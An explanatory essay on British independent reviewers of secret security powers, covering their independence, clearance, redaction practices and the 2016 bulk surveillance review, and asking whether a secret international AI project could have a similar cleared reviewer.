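# Independent cleared reviewers who report publicly on secret powers, and whether a secret international AI project could have one

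## What a cleared independent reviewer does

A cleared reviewer is someone from outside a secret body who has clearance to see its secrets and reports on it. In Britain, such people review the work of the intelligence agencies and the counter-terrorism police, who intercept communications, run informants and restrict the movements of suspects. British governments have commissioned outsiders to review their anti-terrorism laws since 1977, and Britain now has several offices that do this or similar work.

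Voters, journalists and most members of parliament cannot judge a power that officials use in secret. The officials who can see how it works usually belong to the body that uses it. When critics complain, a minister can answer that they would think differently if they had read the files, and nobody outside can tell whether that is true.

### Independence, access and publication

David Anderson, a barrister, served from 2011 to 2017 as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the British office that comes closest to the pure form of independent review. His 2014 article *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* describes three ingredients of such review. The government picks someone independent of it, gives that person unrestricted access to classified documents and national security staff, and promptly publishes the conclusions to Parliament and the public, whether it likes them or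 not. He thought the combination was radical, though each ingredient was unremarkable on its own. In *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, the speech on which he based the article, Anderson (2014) said he knew of only two governments in the world that invited review on those terms.

Independence is the hardest of these to verify from outside. Anderson acknowledged that a reviewer might have "gone native", and he warned that review can hide a power as well as expose it. His example was a judge who in 2011 rejected a challenge to the police power to stop and question travellers at ports, partly because the annual reports of Anderson's predecessor, Lord Carlile, had confirmed the need for that power. Anderson did not suggest that Carlile had lost his independence. But if a reviewer did lose it, courts would give their reports the same weight until somebody noticed.

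Some of the British arrangements protect the reviewer's independence and others weaken it. The post is part-time, and Anderson considered an outside legal practice the surest protection against pressure. But the Home Office, the ministry whose laws the reviewer examines, pays most of the fees and provides a room for reading secret papers, according to the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. Ministers alone decide whether to reappoint the reviewer. The reviewer's independence therefore depends a good deal on the character of the person they choose.

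An independent reviewer who cannot see the secret evidence can offer only an opinion. In 2012 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Anderson whether the government really needed closed court hearings for some civil claims. He told the committee in public that his first briefings were too thin for him to judge, and that he could not tell whether officials were being overcautious or lacked the evidence. The government then let him read all the secret material in seven cases, and he cautiously concluded that a small category of claims did justify having the option. British reviewers have mostly relied on this kind of public pressure. Their access rests on trust and convention, and both sides know that a reviewer who is refused can complain to Parliament or the press.

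Anderson also once carried out a review that was not published. In September 2014 the Prime Minister and two colleagues asked him whether the authorities needed a power to move terrorism suspects away from their home areas, and he reported six days later. Anderson (2017) recalled in *Shades of Independent Review* that he could not persuade the Home Office to publish even a redacted version. The report was still very influential, because ministers were keen to be able to say that they had accepted all ten recommendations. But a reviewer who cannot publish is in effect a confidential adviser. The public could not see Anderson's reasons, and he could not show that his advice followed the evidence and favoured no party.

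### Reviewing, authorising and representing

Three different jobs can go to a cleared outsider, usually a senior lawyer, and they are easy to run together.

A reviewer examines how a body uses a power and reports on it. The Independent Reviewer does this for anti-terrorism law. He reads files, watches police at work, and talks to ministers, spies and people the police have detained. He can recommend that Parliament change the law. He cannot investigate a particular incident or give anyone redress for it.

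Authorising means deciding beforehand whether officials may use a power in a given case. In Britain, judicial commissioners do this. They are serving or former senior judges who work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Under the "double lock", a warrant needs both a minister's decision and a judicial commissioner's approval. Anderson proposed judicial authorisation in 2015. He later noted that the government had agreed to require a senior judge's approval for warrants but kept the minister's decision as well.

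Inspectors at the Commissioner's office (IPCO) also review how public bodies use investigatory powers, which are the legal powers to intercept communications, obtain data, hack devices, carry out surveillance and run informants. Over 600 bodies hold such powers (IPCO, 2026). It can be useful for one office to both approve warrants and inspect their use, because a judge who approves a warrant from a written application doesn't learn from it what the agency later did. The drawback is that the office sometimes inspects conduct that its own judges allowed.

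Some cleared reviewers represent a person whom a court has excluded from part of a case. In a closed material procedure, one side (in practice the government) relies on evidence that the other side may not see. The UK Government defends the procedure as a way for courts to consider sensitive evidence before they rule on claims against public bodies. A special advocate, who is a cleared barrister, reads the secret evidence and speaks for the excluded party in the closed part of the case. A practising special advocate, writing in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021), described the role as a way to reduce the unfairness inherent in the procedure. The role does not remove all of that unfairness. According to the official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the advocate is not responsible to the person they represent and can no longer take that person's instructions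 once the closed phase begins.

A special advocate sees the secret material in one case and argues about that case, while a reviewer can look across many cases. The difference showed in 2012, when the Home Secretary refused to let some special advocates see the material that Anderson had read. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a report to Parliament that it was disappointed, because the advocates' view of the same files would have been the best available test of the government's argument. Special advocates have occasionally commented in public on the system as a whole. When 33 of them did so in 2021, their submission had to be cleared before publication, as one signatory explained in *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

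### Clearance and the duty of candour

Clearance is the state's permission to see secret material, given after vetting. Reviewers generally need a high level of it. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that Anderson had access "at the highest level of security clearance" for his 2015 study of investigatory powers. For a three-month review in 2016, he could recruit only people who already held developed vetting, a high British grade, and he acknowledged that this limited his choice of team. Vetting therefore gives the state under review some say over who may review it.

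Clearance only makes a person eligible to see a file. Someone inside the organisation still has to find it, hand it over and tell the truth about it. Public bodies in Britain owe courts and overseers a duty of candour, which requires them to give the full and accurate facts, including those that harm their own case.

A recent case involving MI5, the domestic security service, shows how much depends on that duty. The BBC's Daniel De Simone, reporting on a High Court judgment of July 2025, listed those MI5 had misled about a single informant, Agent X, including two branches of the High Court, the tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the special advocates. Their clearance had not prevented this. Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, said in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), "Failings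 of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability." The judges had already given a similar warning, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *High Court rejects MI5's inadequate attempts to explain its false evidence*, a statement from the side of the woman who brought a claim against MI5.

### From a closed report to an open one

Only cleared people can see closed material, hearings, reports and judgments, while open ones are available to the parties and the public. Most serious reviews produce both, and a reviewer's findings are most likely to lose detail when they move from closed to open form.

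An invented example shows the steps. An agency collects ferry passenger lists to catch weapons smugglers, and a reviewer finds that it has kept some of them too long. In the closed report the reviewer writes:

> From March to June, the agency kept the records of 412 passengers on the Port Ellery route past the 90-day limit. An update to LANTERN, the program that matches passengers to phone data, had switched deletion off, and two officers knew by April.

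The agency sees a draft first and may correct errors of fact. The finished closed report goes to the minister. Security officials then mark what would help a smuggler, which in this case is the route, the program's name and the use of phone data. The reviewer can deal with those marks by redaction, the removal of passages from the document:

> From March to June, the agency kept the records of 412 passengers on the █████ route past the 90-day limit. An update to █████, the program that █████, had switched deletion off, and two officers knew by April.

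Or the reviewer can write a gist, an open summary that gives the substance without the sensitive detail:

> For some months a technical fault led the agency to keep travel data on several hundred people for longer than the law allows. Some staff knew of the fault before the agency repaired it.

The minister then releases the open version. A redacted text keeps the author's own words and shows where text was removed, whereas a gist is newly written and doesn't show where details were left out. For example, "some staff knew" might mean two people for a few weeks or twenty for a year, so the reader has to trust whoever drafted the gist.

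Real cases follow roughly this course. According to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office*, the office normally shows a draft to the body it inspected so that the body can check the facts. After investigating the Agent X affair, the Commissioner, Leveson, delivered the closed report to ministers and the courts on 6 July 2026 and a security-checked open version to the government on 8 July. It was up to the Prime Minister to decide whether to publish the open report, which came out on 16 July. Months earlier, in IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC*, Leveson had cautioned that he had "limited control" over several of the steps between a first draft and publication. Anderson's reports took three to six weeks to appear, which included time for security checks, briefings for ministers and printing.

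The rules on who decides what to redact differ between bodies. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee must leave out of its reports anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting it, considers prejudicial to the agencies' work. But under the *Justice and Security Act 2013* the committee must also state whether it has left anything out, so readers know when material is missing. Anderson sometimes put classified material in a separate document instead. His 2017 report on that year's terrorist attacks was open, and a highly classified letter to the Prime Minister and others accompanied it.

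A government may argue that even a gist would give a secret away. Gunmen killed Liam Paul Thompson in Belfast in 1994, and the coroner at his inquest wanted to disclose a gist of one folder of police documents. The Chief Constable objected to her first wording but accepted a revised one. The Secretary of State for Northern Ireland opposed any gist. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (2025), five justices unanimously refused to allow either version. They also held that when a court permits a gist, it replaces the underlying documents as evidence.

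Sales and Stephens (2025) explained in the full judgment, *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State*, that a court will normally accept the minister's assessment of the danger to national security unless it is irrational or has no evidence behind it. The court then weighs that danger against the interest in open justice for itself. Timing also contributed to the outcome, because the inquest had run past a statutory deadline and could no longer reach findings. Still, a police chief and a minister had looked at the same folder and disagreed about whether a summary was safe, and a reviewer negotiating an open text can expect similar disagreements.

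### Neither confirm nor deny, and originator control

The Secretary of State based the objection on the policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND), under which the agencies refuse to say whether, for example, someone is their agent. Sales and Stephens quoted a Northern Irish judge's classic justification from 2003. If officials confirm that a man is an agent, terrorists may kill him. If they deny it, suspicion may fall on someone else. After one denial, silence about the next man will look like an admission, and if officials deny it for everyone, nobody will believe them. Sales and Stephens added that an agent in a dangerous foreign country might see a disclosure in Belfast and wonder whether he can trust his own handlers.

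The reasoning is sound within limits, and it explains why an agency might resist issuing even a harmless-looking denial. Critics object to how broadly the policy is applied. *Legacy Issues* (Deb, Murray and Tan, 2025) criticised the government for applying it "in a blanket fashion" to cases about state agents in the Northern Ireland conflict. In the Agent X litigation, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, official silence kept key evidence from the woman bringing a claim against MI5. De Simone reported that the High Court found MI5 had maintained the policy long after any justification for it had gone. A cleared reviewer may well know whether someone was an agent, but where the policy applies, the open report has to read the same either way.

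Under originator control, a state may pass on another state's secret information only with that state's consent. Anderson, who called this rule the "control principle", examined it in 2012, after British courts had claimed the power to disclose American intelligence in open proceedings. He questioned British agencies and then officials in Washington, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted his evidence that intelligence partners were nervous about disclosure. That dispute was about publication, but read literally, the rule also covers showing the material to a reviewer from outside the agency that received it. A foreign government could therefore stop a reviewer from seeing the material as well as from publishing it.

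### A secret international AI project

In a secret international AI project, several states jointly build advanced AI and withhold its model weights, training methods and test results from the public. Model weights are the numbers a system acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the system on suitable computers. The test results cover what the system can do, including any dangerous abilities, and how it behaves. Some of these secrets would belong to one participating state and some to all of them, and a reviewer would need access to both kinds.

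## The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

### From a one-off review to a statutory post

The Independent Reviewer's office grew out of a temporary emergency Act that Parliament passed in November 1974, eight days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act banned the IRA, gave the police wide powers of arrest and detention, and allowed ministers to keep people out of either Great Britain or Northern Ireland. Parliament had to renew the powers every six months at first, and later every year. In the renewal debate of March 1977, the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, said he wanted to reassure people who did not support the IRA but were worried about civil liberties. That December the government asked Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to assess how the legislation was working.

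Shackleton had to begin by "accepting the continuing need for legislation against terrorism", according to Anderson's 2014 history of the office. He could criticise particular powers, but his remit did not cover whether Britain needed special laws at all. He reported in August 1978, and on his advice the government cut the maximum detention under port powers to seven days and began to publish quarterly statistics. But it kept the offence of withholding information about terrorism, which he had wanted to lapse in Great Britain.

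Annual review began in 1984. Some parliamentarians wanted that year's anti-terrorism Act to set up a commission of inquiry, and researchers at the University of Birmingham found that Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, offered a yearly review to avoid one. He promised the House of Lords that the reviewer would see all relevant papers, including sensitive security information and ministers' correspondence. Since some of the evidence would stay secret, the reviewer would be someone "whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions", though not a judge. The Act contained none of this, so the three reviewers who served in succession until 2001 worked only on the basis of Elton's speech.

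The Terrorism Act 2000 made the temporary powers permanent and required the Home Secretary to lay a yearly report before Parliament, without specifying who should write it. Lord Carlile, a former MP, agreed to do so on 11 September 2001, a few hours before the attacks in the United States. According to the history on the Independent Reviewer's website, the office first gained a statutory basis in 2005, and only for control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects whom no court had convicted. Section 36 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* (2006) replaced the reporting duty in the 2000 Act with a duty to appoint a reviewer, according to the Act's official notes.

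*Terrorism Act 2006, Section 36* (2006) now requires the Home Secretary to appoint someone to review the Terrorism Act 2000 and Part 1 of the 2006 Act. The reviewer must report on the 2000 Act at least once a year and make sure that somebody reviews any case in which the police hold a suspect for more than 14 days. Since the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, Section 45* (2015) came into force, the reviewer has been free to choose when to review Part 1 of the 2006 Act, but must tell the Home Secretary by 31 January what they plan to review that year. Section 36 contains no right to see documents, no qualifications for the post, no fixed term and no protection against dismissal.

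The National Security Act 2023 created a parallel post for state threats, meaning hostile activity by foreign governments such as espionage, sabotage and political interference. Jonathan Hall, a barrister who had been Independent Reviewer since 2019, became the first person to hold it in February 2024.

Both remits consist of named statutes, so when Parliament copies a power into another law, the copy can fall outside them. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, gave the example of a border security bill that borrowed terrorism offences for use against organised immigration crime, a field with no equivalent reviewer.

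### Appointment, pay and access

Three strangers came to Anderson's chambers, having told his clerks that the Home Office wanted legal advice, and offered him the post on the Home Secretary's behalf. He later called this method indefensible. In 2013 the government brought the post under the rules for public appointments, which require an open competition.

The Home Office's *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), the advertisement for the latest competition, opened in June 2026. It offered £202,800 a year for about 156 days' work, set a three-year term, and listed "Home Secretary" under "Reporting to". Candidates had to hold or obtain developed vetting. A panel of three, including two officials from the Home Office's Homeland Security Group, would decide which candidates were good enough. Ministers appointed the panel, and officials consulted them at each stage. Ministers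 would then choose among the candidates the panel approved, or reject them all and start again.

The reviewer has very little help. The reviewer's website mentions no staff, only a special adviser, the law professor Clive Walker, who has sent successive reviewers reading lists since 2011 and sometimes assists on projects. Home Office officials help to arrange visits and meetings. Anderson admitted that he failed to do justice to some topics because he worked alone, but he thought working alone also had an advantage, since every conclusion he published came from his own reading and interviews.

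Australia's equivalent can compel witnesses to attend and produce documents, but the British reviewer has only Lord Elton's promise and the practice that followed it. Anderson said that reviewers had in practice received what they needed, and he didn't think a statutory right was urgent. But reviewers can threaten to complain publicly only about refusals they know of. If officials leave out a file, nothing in section 36 would reveal the omission.

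Reviewers have nevertheless gained extensive access by convention. After 2019, Hall attended almost every meeting of the Home Office group that advises on which organisations to ban, so he heard officials argue before the minister decided. He was impressed by how hard they challenged one another. This kind of access is more useful than a finished file, because files tend to leave out the doubts. It also brings the reviewer close to the people whose decisions he will later judge. Hall said he did phone-ins and hostile interviews partly to guard against becoming "institutionalised".

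The state threats post has one stricter condition. According to the Home Office's *Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2026), the holder must draft all reviews at the Home Office, under a memorandum of understanding. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it means the reviewer writes inside the department under review.

### Publication and reply

Hall sent the Home Secretary a draft of his annual report each November. Officials checked it for secrets and factual errors, and he expected publication early in the new year. Section 36 contains no procedure for redacting a report after this check. The Home Secretary must lay "a copy of it" before Parliament, so any argument over sensitive passages happens at the draft stage, where the public can't follow it.

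The minister must lay the report before Parliament as soon as satisfied that doing so will not prejudice criminal proceedings. The section allows no other ground for delay, but it sets no deadline, and the minister decides when the condition is met. Anderson's reports generally appeared within weeks. In his report on 2024, which was published on 29 April 2026, Hall regretted that his report on 2022 had come out only in November 2024 and his report on 2023 only in July 2025.

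The government replies to the reviewer's reports by custom, since section 36 does not require it to, and its replies are slow. The Home Office took about nine months to answer Anderson's 140-page report of June 2012, and its reply was nine pages long. Anderson later noted on the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation that the reply to his September 2015 report had taken 14 months. Things had improved somewhat by 2025, when the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, sent Hall a letter, *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025).

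| Report published | Formal reply | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | March 2013 | about 9 months |
| September 2015 | November 2016 | 14 months |
| July 2025 | December 2025 | about 5 months |

On the day the April 2026 report appeared, Mahmood promised a formal response "in due course" in a written statement (Home Office, *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, 2026).

### What became of some recommendations

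Anderson argued that counting accepted recommendations is not a way to measure the office's worth, and his own record supports this. The Treasury promptly carried out all 12 of his recommendations on freezing terrorists' assets, which were technical and attracted little notice. The government rejected his proposal that people arrested under the Terrorism Act should be able to apply for bail, as he had fully expected.

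An accepted recommendation can also commit the government to very little, yet a tally would count it the same as a change in the law. Aid agencies working in territory that terrorists control risk breaking the law on terrorist funding if some of the aid is diverted. Hall wanted Parliament to allow general licences, under which ministers would define in advance what humanitarian work is lawful. In April 2026 he reported that the government had accepted two of his recommendations on this. It had agreed that three senior ministers should meet to discuss the subject and that officials should consult a working group.

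Carlile recommended a two-year limit on control orders. He had read the secret files and knew that the limit would free some dangerous people from restrictions. The coalition government adopted it in late 2011, when it replaced control orders with a milder system known as TPIMs. In the first two months of 2014, the restrictions expired on several people, including two men whom the Home Secretary and the High Court believed to have taken part in a plot to bring down transatlantic airliners.

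In March 2014 Anderson proposed changes to the same system. He wanted ministers to meet a higher standard of proof before imposing restrictions, but also wanted tighter limits on where suspects could go and stronger powers to make them attend deradicalisation work. The government put all of this in a bill that November. Anderson writes in *The Independent Review of UK Terrorism Law* that ministers acted only after the official threat level had risen and there was pressure to deal with fighters returning from Syria. His unpublished review that September was part of the same episode. Ministers can leave a reviewer's proposal unused until events make it useful to them, and then have a respectable text to adopt.

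Hall's most consequential proposal concerned bodies that work for foreign states, such as Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. His report *State Threats and Terrorism* appeared on 19 May 2025, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Reports*. Parliament later passed the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which lets the Home Secretary designate state-linked organisations that act against Britain. Hall published a note on the bill, as he did with other national security bills, and MPs and peers often cited such notes. The reviewer's website says his report "paved the way" for the new power, and Jewish News' *Former judge Rupert Jones replaces Jonathan Hall KC as terror laws watchdog* describes the link similarly. The website is not a neutral source on the office's influence, but the report did come before the Act, and the interval was short for a new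 national security power.

The reviewer recommended giving ministers more power in this case, but he has also advised against doing so. After a teenager murdered children at a dance class in Southport in 2024, the government asked whether the legal definition of terrorism should change to cover such attacks. In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Hall (2025) answered that the definition was already wide and should stay as it was. He suggested that the government consider a separate offence of planning a mass killing without a terrorist motive.

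### The April 2026 report and Palestine Action

The ban on Palestine Action tested whether a reviewer could criticise a policy while the government was litigating over it. Palestine Action was a British direct-action group whose members vandalised aircraft at the Brize Norton air force base in June 2025. The following month the government banned it as a terrorist organisation. This made it a crime to belong to the group, invite support for it or display a placard suggesting support, and police arrested people for holding signs.

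The ban relied on an unusual part of the Terrorism Act 2000, under which politically motivated action can count as terrorism if it "involves serious damage to property", even when it endangers nobody. Hall pointed out that no court had ruled on what those words mean. In ordinary criminal law, courts have interpreted "damage" broadly enough to include water-soluble paint on a pavement. An earlier definition of terrorism referred to violence, but the current one doesn't. Hall concluded that the current definition might therefore cover someone who pours a can of paint very slowly over an artwork, provided a court considered the damage serious.

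He thought it "unthinkable" to drop property damage from the definition altogether. A group that bombed empty schools at weekends or cut off a city's electricity could terrify people and coerce a government without meaning to injure anyone, and security guards or firefighters might be hurt anyway. If Parliament wanted to narrow the clause, he suggested that the law could require a risk to life, a minimum value or likely prison sentence, the use of explosives or violence, or a connection with national security. It could also exempt protests that put nobody in danger.

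Hall also worried about a placard reading "I oppose genocide. I oppose the proscription of Palestine Action". The offence requires only reasonable suspicion that the person holding the sign supports the group, and the prosecution does not have to prove intention. On one reading, objecting to the ban might itself be a crime. This troubled Hall, since people must be free to disagree in public with a Home Secretary's decision. He suggested reading the offence more narrowly, but admitted this might be "descending to semantics".

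Press coverage made the report sound harsher than it was. Reuters' *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech* reported Hall as saying that the government risked stretching counter-terrorism law beyond its original purpose. Hall's wording in the report is more tentative, and he praises the care with which police and the Home Secretary use their powers. He also put off judging the ban itself until his next report because several court cases were pending. By publication, the High Court had found the ban unlawful on free speech grounds, but it remained in force while the government appealed.

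Hall had been much less reticent outside his report. In 2025 he publicly defended the ban, saying that the Home Secretary clearly meant to dismantle "an organisation of serious saboteurs who have given up on parliamentary democracy". He argued that ordinary criminal law could not deal with the group's funding, training and recruitment. His support for the ban was consistent with his view that the underlying definition was too vague. But he had sided with the government in an ongoing dispute before he formally reviewed the decision, which would have given a supporter of Palestine Action some reason to doubt that his review would be neutral.

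Clearance made little difference to the part of the report that drew most attention. Hall's case about property damage relies on statutes, judgments and earlier published reviews, which anyone can read. The Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice, an unofficial body that reported in November 2025, had already reached a similar position. It recommended that property damage should count only where it causes "serious risk to life, national security, or public safety" or involves means such as arson or explosives (quoted in The National, 2025). Hall's access mattered more for findings that drew less attention. For instance, he could say that he was satisfied about the one occasion in 2024 when police delayed a suspect's access to a solicitor. An outsider could not have checked the details behind that published statistic.

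### Searchlight or veil

Anderson subtitled his 2014 history "Searchlight or Veil?". "Veil" refers to the criticism that review protects the powers it examines, because the public hears that a trusted lawyer has seen everything and is broadly content, and stops asking questions. Anderson conceded that this can happen, and the 2011 ruling on port powers that relied on Carlile's reports is a damaging example. The history of the office also gives the criticism some support. Rees had wanted to reassure the public, and Elton had wanted a reviewer whose name would carry weight. Parliament's regular renewal debates never led it to repeal the powers.

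A lot depends on who the reviewer is. In 1994, the legal scholar Conor Gearty called Colville "a persistent nuisance to the Executive", partly because Colville had recommended as early as 1987 that ministers give up the power to exclude people from parts of the United Kingdom. Gearty thought Colville's successor, Rowe, was uncritical. Anderson replied that Rowe later showed integrity by continuing to defend exclusion orders even though a new minister intended to let them lapse. This answers the suspicion that Rowe told ministers what they wanted to hear, but not Gearty's complaint that he had been too easily persuaded that the powers were necessary.

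Anderson's broader defence was that a reviewer's findings are available to everybody, including people who want to abolish the power. Carlile's reports are again the best example, because they helped one challenge to succeed as well as helping to defeat another. Police could once stop and search people without suspecting them of anything, and they did so more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009. Carlile told them they were overusing the power. They cut back, but too late to save it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in 2010, relying extensively on his reports.

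Port powers, which also required no suspicion, eventually moved in the same direction. In 2011 and 2012 Anderson recommended a public consultation on them. He also revealed that police claimed the right to copy everything on a traveller's phone without suspicion or a warrant. The Home Secretary agreed to consult, but only on six fairly modest changes. Interest grew sharply in August 2013, when police at Heathrow detained David Miranda, who they thought might be carrying secret American documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the law 16 times in one day. That November, in a case where all sides cited Anderson's reports, the High Court ruled that people held at ports could have a solicitor present during questioning. Police practice and a government bill changed as a result.

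In each of these cases, the review provided facts, but the pressure came from courts or events. Anderson himself attributed the loosening of anti-terrorism law between 2010 and 2012 mainly to the manifestos of the parties in power, and partly to judges in Strasbourg. The reviewer's role was therefore more modest than the word "searchlight" suggests, but the reviews gave the government's opponents too much useful material to be only a "veil".

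It is harder to establish how often governments take a reviewer's advice. Anderson said in 2014 that it would be interesting to test claims about the office's influence over the previous 35 years, but there does not seem to be an independent study of acceptance rates. The University of Birmingham project set out to map review bodies and their powers, not to measure how often their advice is accepted. Anderson's own figures measure how much attention reviewers received. Members of both Houses referred to his evidence 87 times in the debates on the Justice and Security Bill, and more than 30 court cases since 2003 had cited a reviewer's statistics, evidence or opinions. He observed that politicians in heated debates tended to use his reports selectively.

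Hall said in 2026 that judges now question the factual basis of a government's national security assessments only lightly. If so, the reviewer may be one of the few outsiders who look at those facts, and courts are less likely to correct a mistaken assurance from him.

### The handover to Rupert Jones

In November 2026 Mahmood appointed Rupert Jones to succeed Hall, who said after more than seven years in the role that it was time for "a fresh pair of eyes". Jones is a former Upper Tribunal judge who had appeared as an advocate before the House of Lords, the Supreme Court and the Privy Council, LBC's *New terror laws watchdog vows to pay attention to ‘liberty and security’* reported. He promised to consider both liberty and security.

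The change was orderly, but earlier ones have not always been. Hall's predecessor, Max Hill, left in October 2018, and the post stood empty for about six months, according to Police Professional's *New terror watchdog appointed after six-month vacancy*. Section 36 obliges the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer but sets no time limit for filling a vacancy, so a minister who wanted to avoid scrutiny for a while could delay the appointment.

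Hall depended on the Home Office to stay in post. *Reappointment of Jonathan Hall QC as Independent Reviewer* (2022) announced his second three-year term, and the Home Secretary later added 18 months to both his posts. Jones will face the same process, and the 2026 advertisement made any second term subject to satisfactory annual appraisals. A reviewer who hopes to stay therefore has a reason to keep the department content.

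The record suggests that ministers have not often used this leverage. Colville kept his post for years while urging the government to give up one of its powers. Anderson told Parliament in 2012 that ministers were asking for too much in their plans for closed court hearings, and he stayed until 2017. But a Home Secretary who wanted mild reviews would find it easier to appoint a mild reviewer than to remove a critical one, and outsiders cannot know who was left off the shortlist for being too troublesome.

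Jones's workload may also matter. *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website* lists him as reviewer of both terrorism and state threats legislation. The terrorism post was advertised at about three days a week with pay of £202,800, and the state threats post at two days with pay of £130,000. Although the terrorism advertisement leaves the exact hours to the holder, the two posts together come close to a full-time job, which would leave little time for the outside practice that Anderson valued. In 2026, Hall found that his second post and three extra reports had already cut into his work at the bar.

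## The 2016 review of bulk surveillance powers

In the summer of 2016 Anderson, who was still Independent Reviewer, tested whether the intelligence agencies needed their bulk powers. These are investigatory powers that collect data on many people, most of whom are not suspects. Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill, which contained four of them:

- Under bulk interception, GCHQ, the agency that gathers intelligence from communications, copies traffic from some of the links that carry international messages and searches it.
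- Under bulk acquisition, phone and internet companies give the agencies records of who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said.
- Under bulk equipment interference, GCHQ would hack devices overseas on a large scale, without knowing beforehand which ones belonged to suspects.
- Bulk personal datasets are databases about large numbers of people that the agencies keep and search.

### Why Parliament wanted a test

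The Bill followed Edward Snowden's leaks, which had led many people to suspect that British agencies were using broad powers under laws that few understood. Anderson had examined those laws in *A Question of Trust*, a nine-month study published in June 2015, and recommended that Parliament replace them with a single comprehensible Act. He had questioned GCHQ staff about real cases and concluded that bulk interception helped fight terrorism, but he had not asked whether less intrusive methods would have worked as well. Equipment interference and personal datasets were outside his remit. Officials had briefed him on bulk acquisition, but he could not mention it because the government did not admit to using it until November 2015.

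In March 2016 the UK government published an "operational case" for the bulk powers alongside the Bill, arguing that the powers worked and that the agencies could not do without them. It contained 19 anonymised examples, some of them hypothetical. Critics said the examples were too general to test, and Anderson agreed. According to the civil liberties group Liberty (2021), pressure from campaigners, the Labour opposition and a parliamentary committee then led the government to commission a review from him.

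*Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) reprints the letters in which Labour's Keir Starmer and the security minister, John Hayes, settled the review's scope. Starmer wanted it to cover whether the powers were necessary as well as useful. Hayes agreed, and said the team would ask whether other investigative methods could have achieved the same results. The review would not consider what safeguards the powers should have, or whether they were proportionate, meaning whether their benefits justified the intrusion on privacy. Ministers said those questions were for Parliament.

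### The team and its evidence

Anderson chose three people to help him. Bob Nowill had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering before moving to the telecoms company BT. Gordon Meldrum had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency and had used the agencies' secret reports to fight organised crime. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had worked as a special advocate, challenging the government's secret evidence.

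So two of the three had produced or used secret intelligence in their work. Anderson thought the team could not have questioned GCHQ properly without Nowill's knowledge of its systems, and he is probably right, since very few people outside the agency understand them. He also consulted privacy groups and academics to hear from people with no such ties, and the team put many of their criticisms to the agencies.

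The team spent one day at MI5, one at MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and two at GCHQ, and individual members made further visits. They watched analysts at work and questioned about 85 officials. Anderson required the agencies to prove their claims from scratch, even where earlier cleared reviewers had accepted them.

He first had to define success. Arrests are easy to count but are a poor measure, because much intelligence work happens long before an arrest and a successful operation usually draws on several sources. At his request, the agencies divided their work into identifying a threat, understanding it and acting on it. He then asked whether a bulk power had made "a significant contribution" at any of these stages. This test is realistic but generous, because a power can contribute a lot to an investigation that would have succeeded without it. His conclusions therefore depended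 heavily on the separate question of whether other methods could have achieved the same result.

The agencies supplied some 60 case studies. The team checked many of them by reading intelligence reports written at the time and questioning people who had worked on the operations. GCHQ provided 13 cases on bulk interception, and Anderson disclosed, to his credit, that for four of these the team neither saw documents nor spoke to anyone involved. He knew two of the four from his 2015 study. The other two were the ones he listed under organised crime, yet he concluded that bulk interception had proved vital in that field, among others. That conclusion may well be sound, because the team had read other GCHQ papers on the power's uses and one of the cyber-attack cases involved a criminal gang.

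He also asked for internal papers in which staff discussed how useful the powers were, including any that harmed the agencies' case. Officials called the request unprecedented but handed over a large quantity without redaction. In one paper, GCHQ admitted "shortcomings" in an area of its hacking work, and others recorded incidents in which its hacking had made people's computers fail. Such papers are better evidence than a presentation to a reviewer, because the staff who wrote them had less reason to impress anyone. Some were written to persuade, however, such as a 2015 paper on the value of bulk interception that GCHQ wrote to support a bid for funding.

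Liberty had urged Anderson to inspect failures as well as successes, but the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed. Managers told him that analysts who did not find an answer kept searching until they did. Nobody counted failed searches of personal datasets either. Anderson had the impression that the agencies considered bulk interception so obviously valuable that they had never felt a need to measure its value. He could establish that the powers had often worked, but not how often they had failed.

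### Alternatives and verdicts

GCHQ said it may need a bulk warrant to read a suspect's messages even when it already knows his email address, because foreign phone and internet companies might refuse to help or take too long. The internet also splits messages into packets that can travel by different routes, so GCHQ might not collect them all under a targeted warrant. After terrorist attacks in France, GCHQ had to sort through about 1,600 leads quickly, and Anderson accepted that separate requests to foreign companies would have been far too slow.

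Bulk acquisition had a more plausible substitute, because British companies already had to keep communications records and the agencies could ask for them one suspect at a time. MI5 replied that holding the data in one place made searches faster and allowed more complex analysis, and its internal papers supported this. Anderson also considered a "request filter" that the Home Office was planning, which would search several companies' records together and might eventually do the same job. Officials told him they had not yet begun to design it, so he accepted MI5's argument for the time being.

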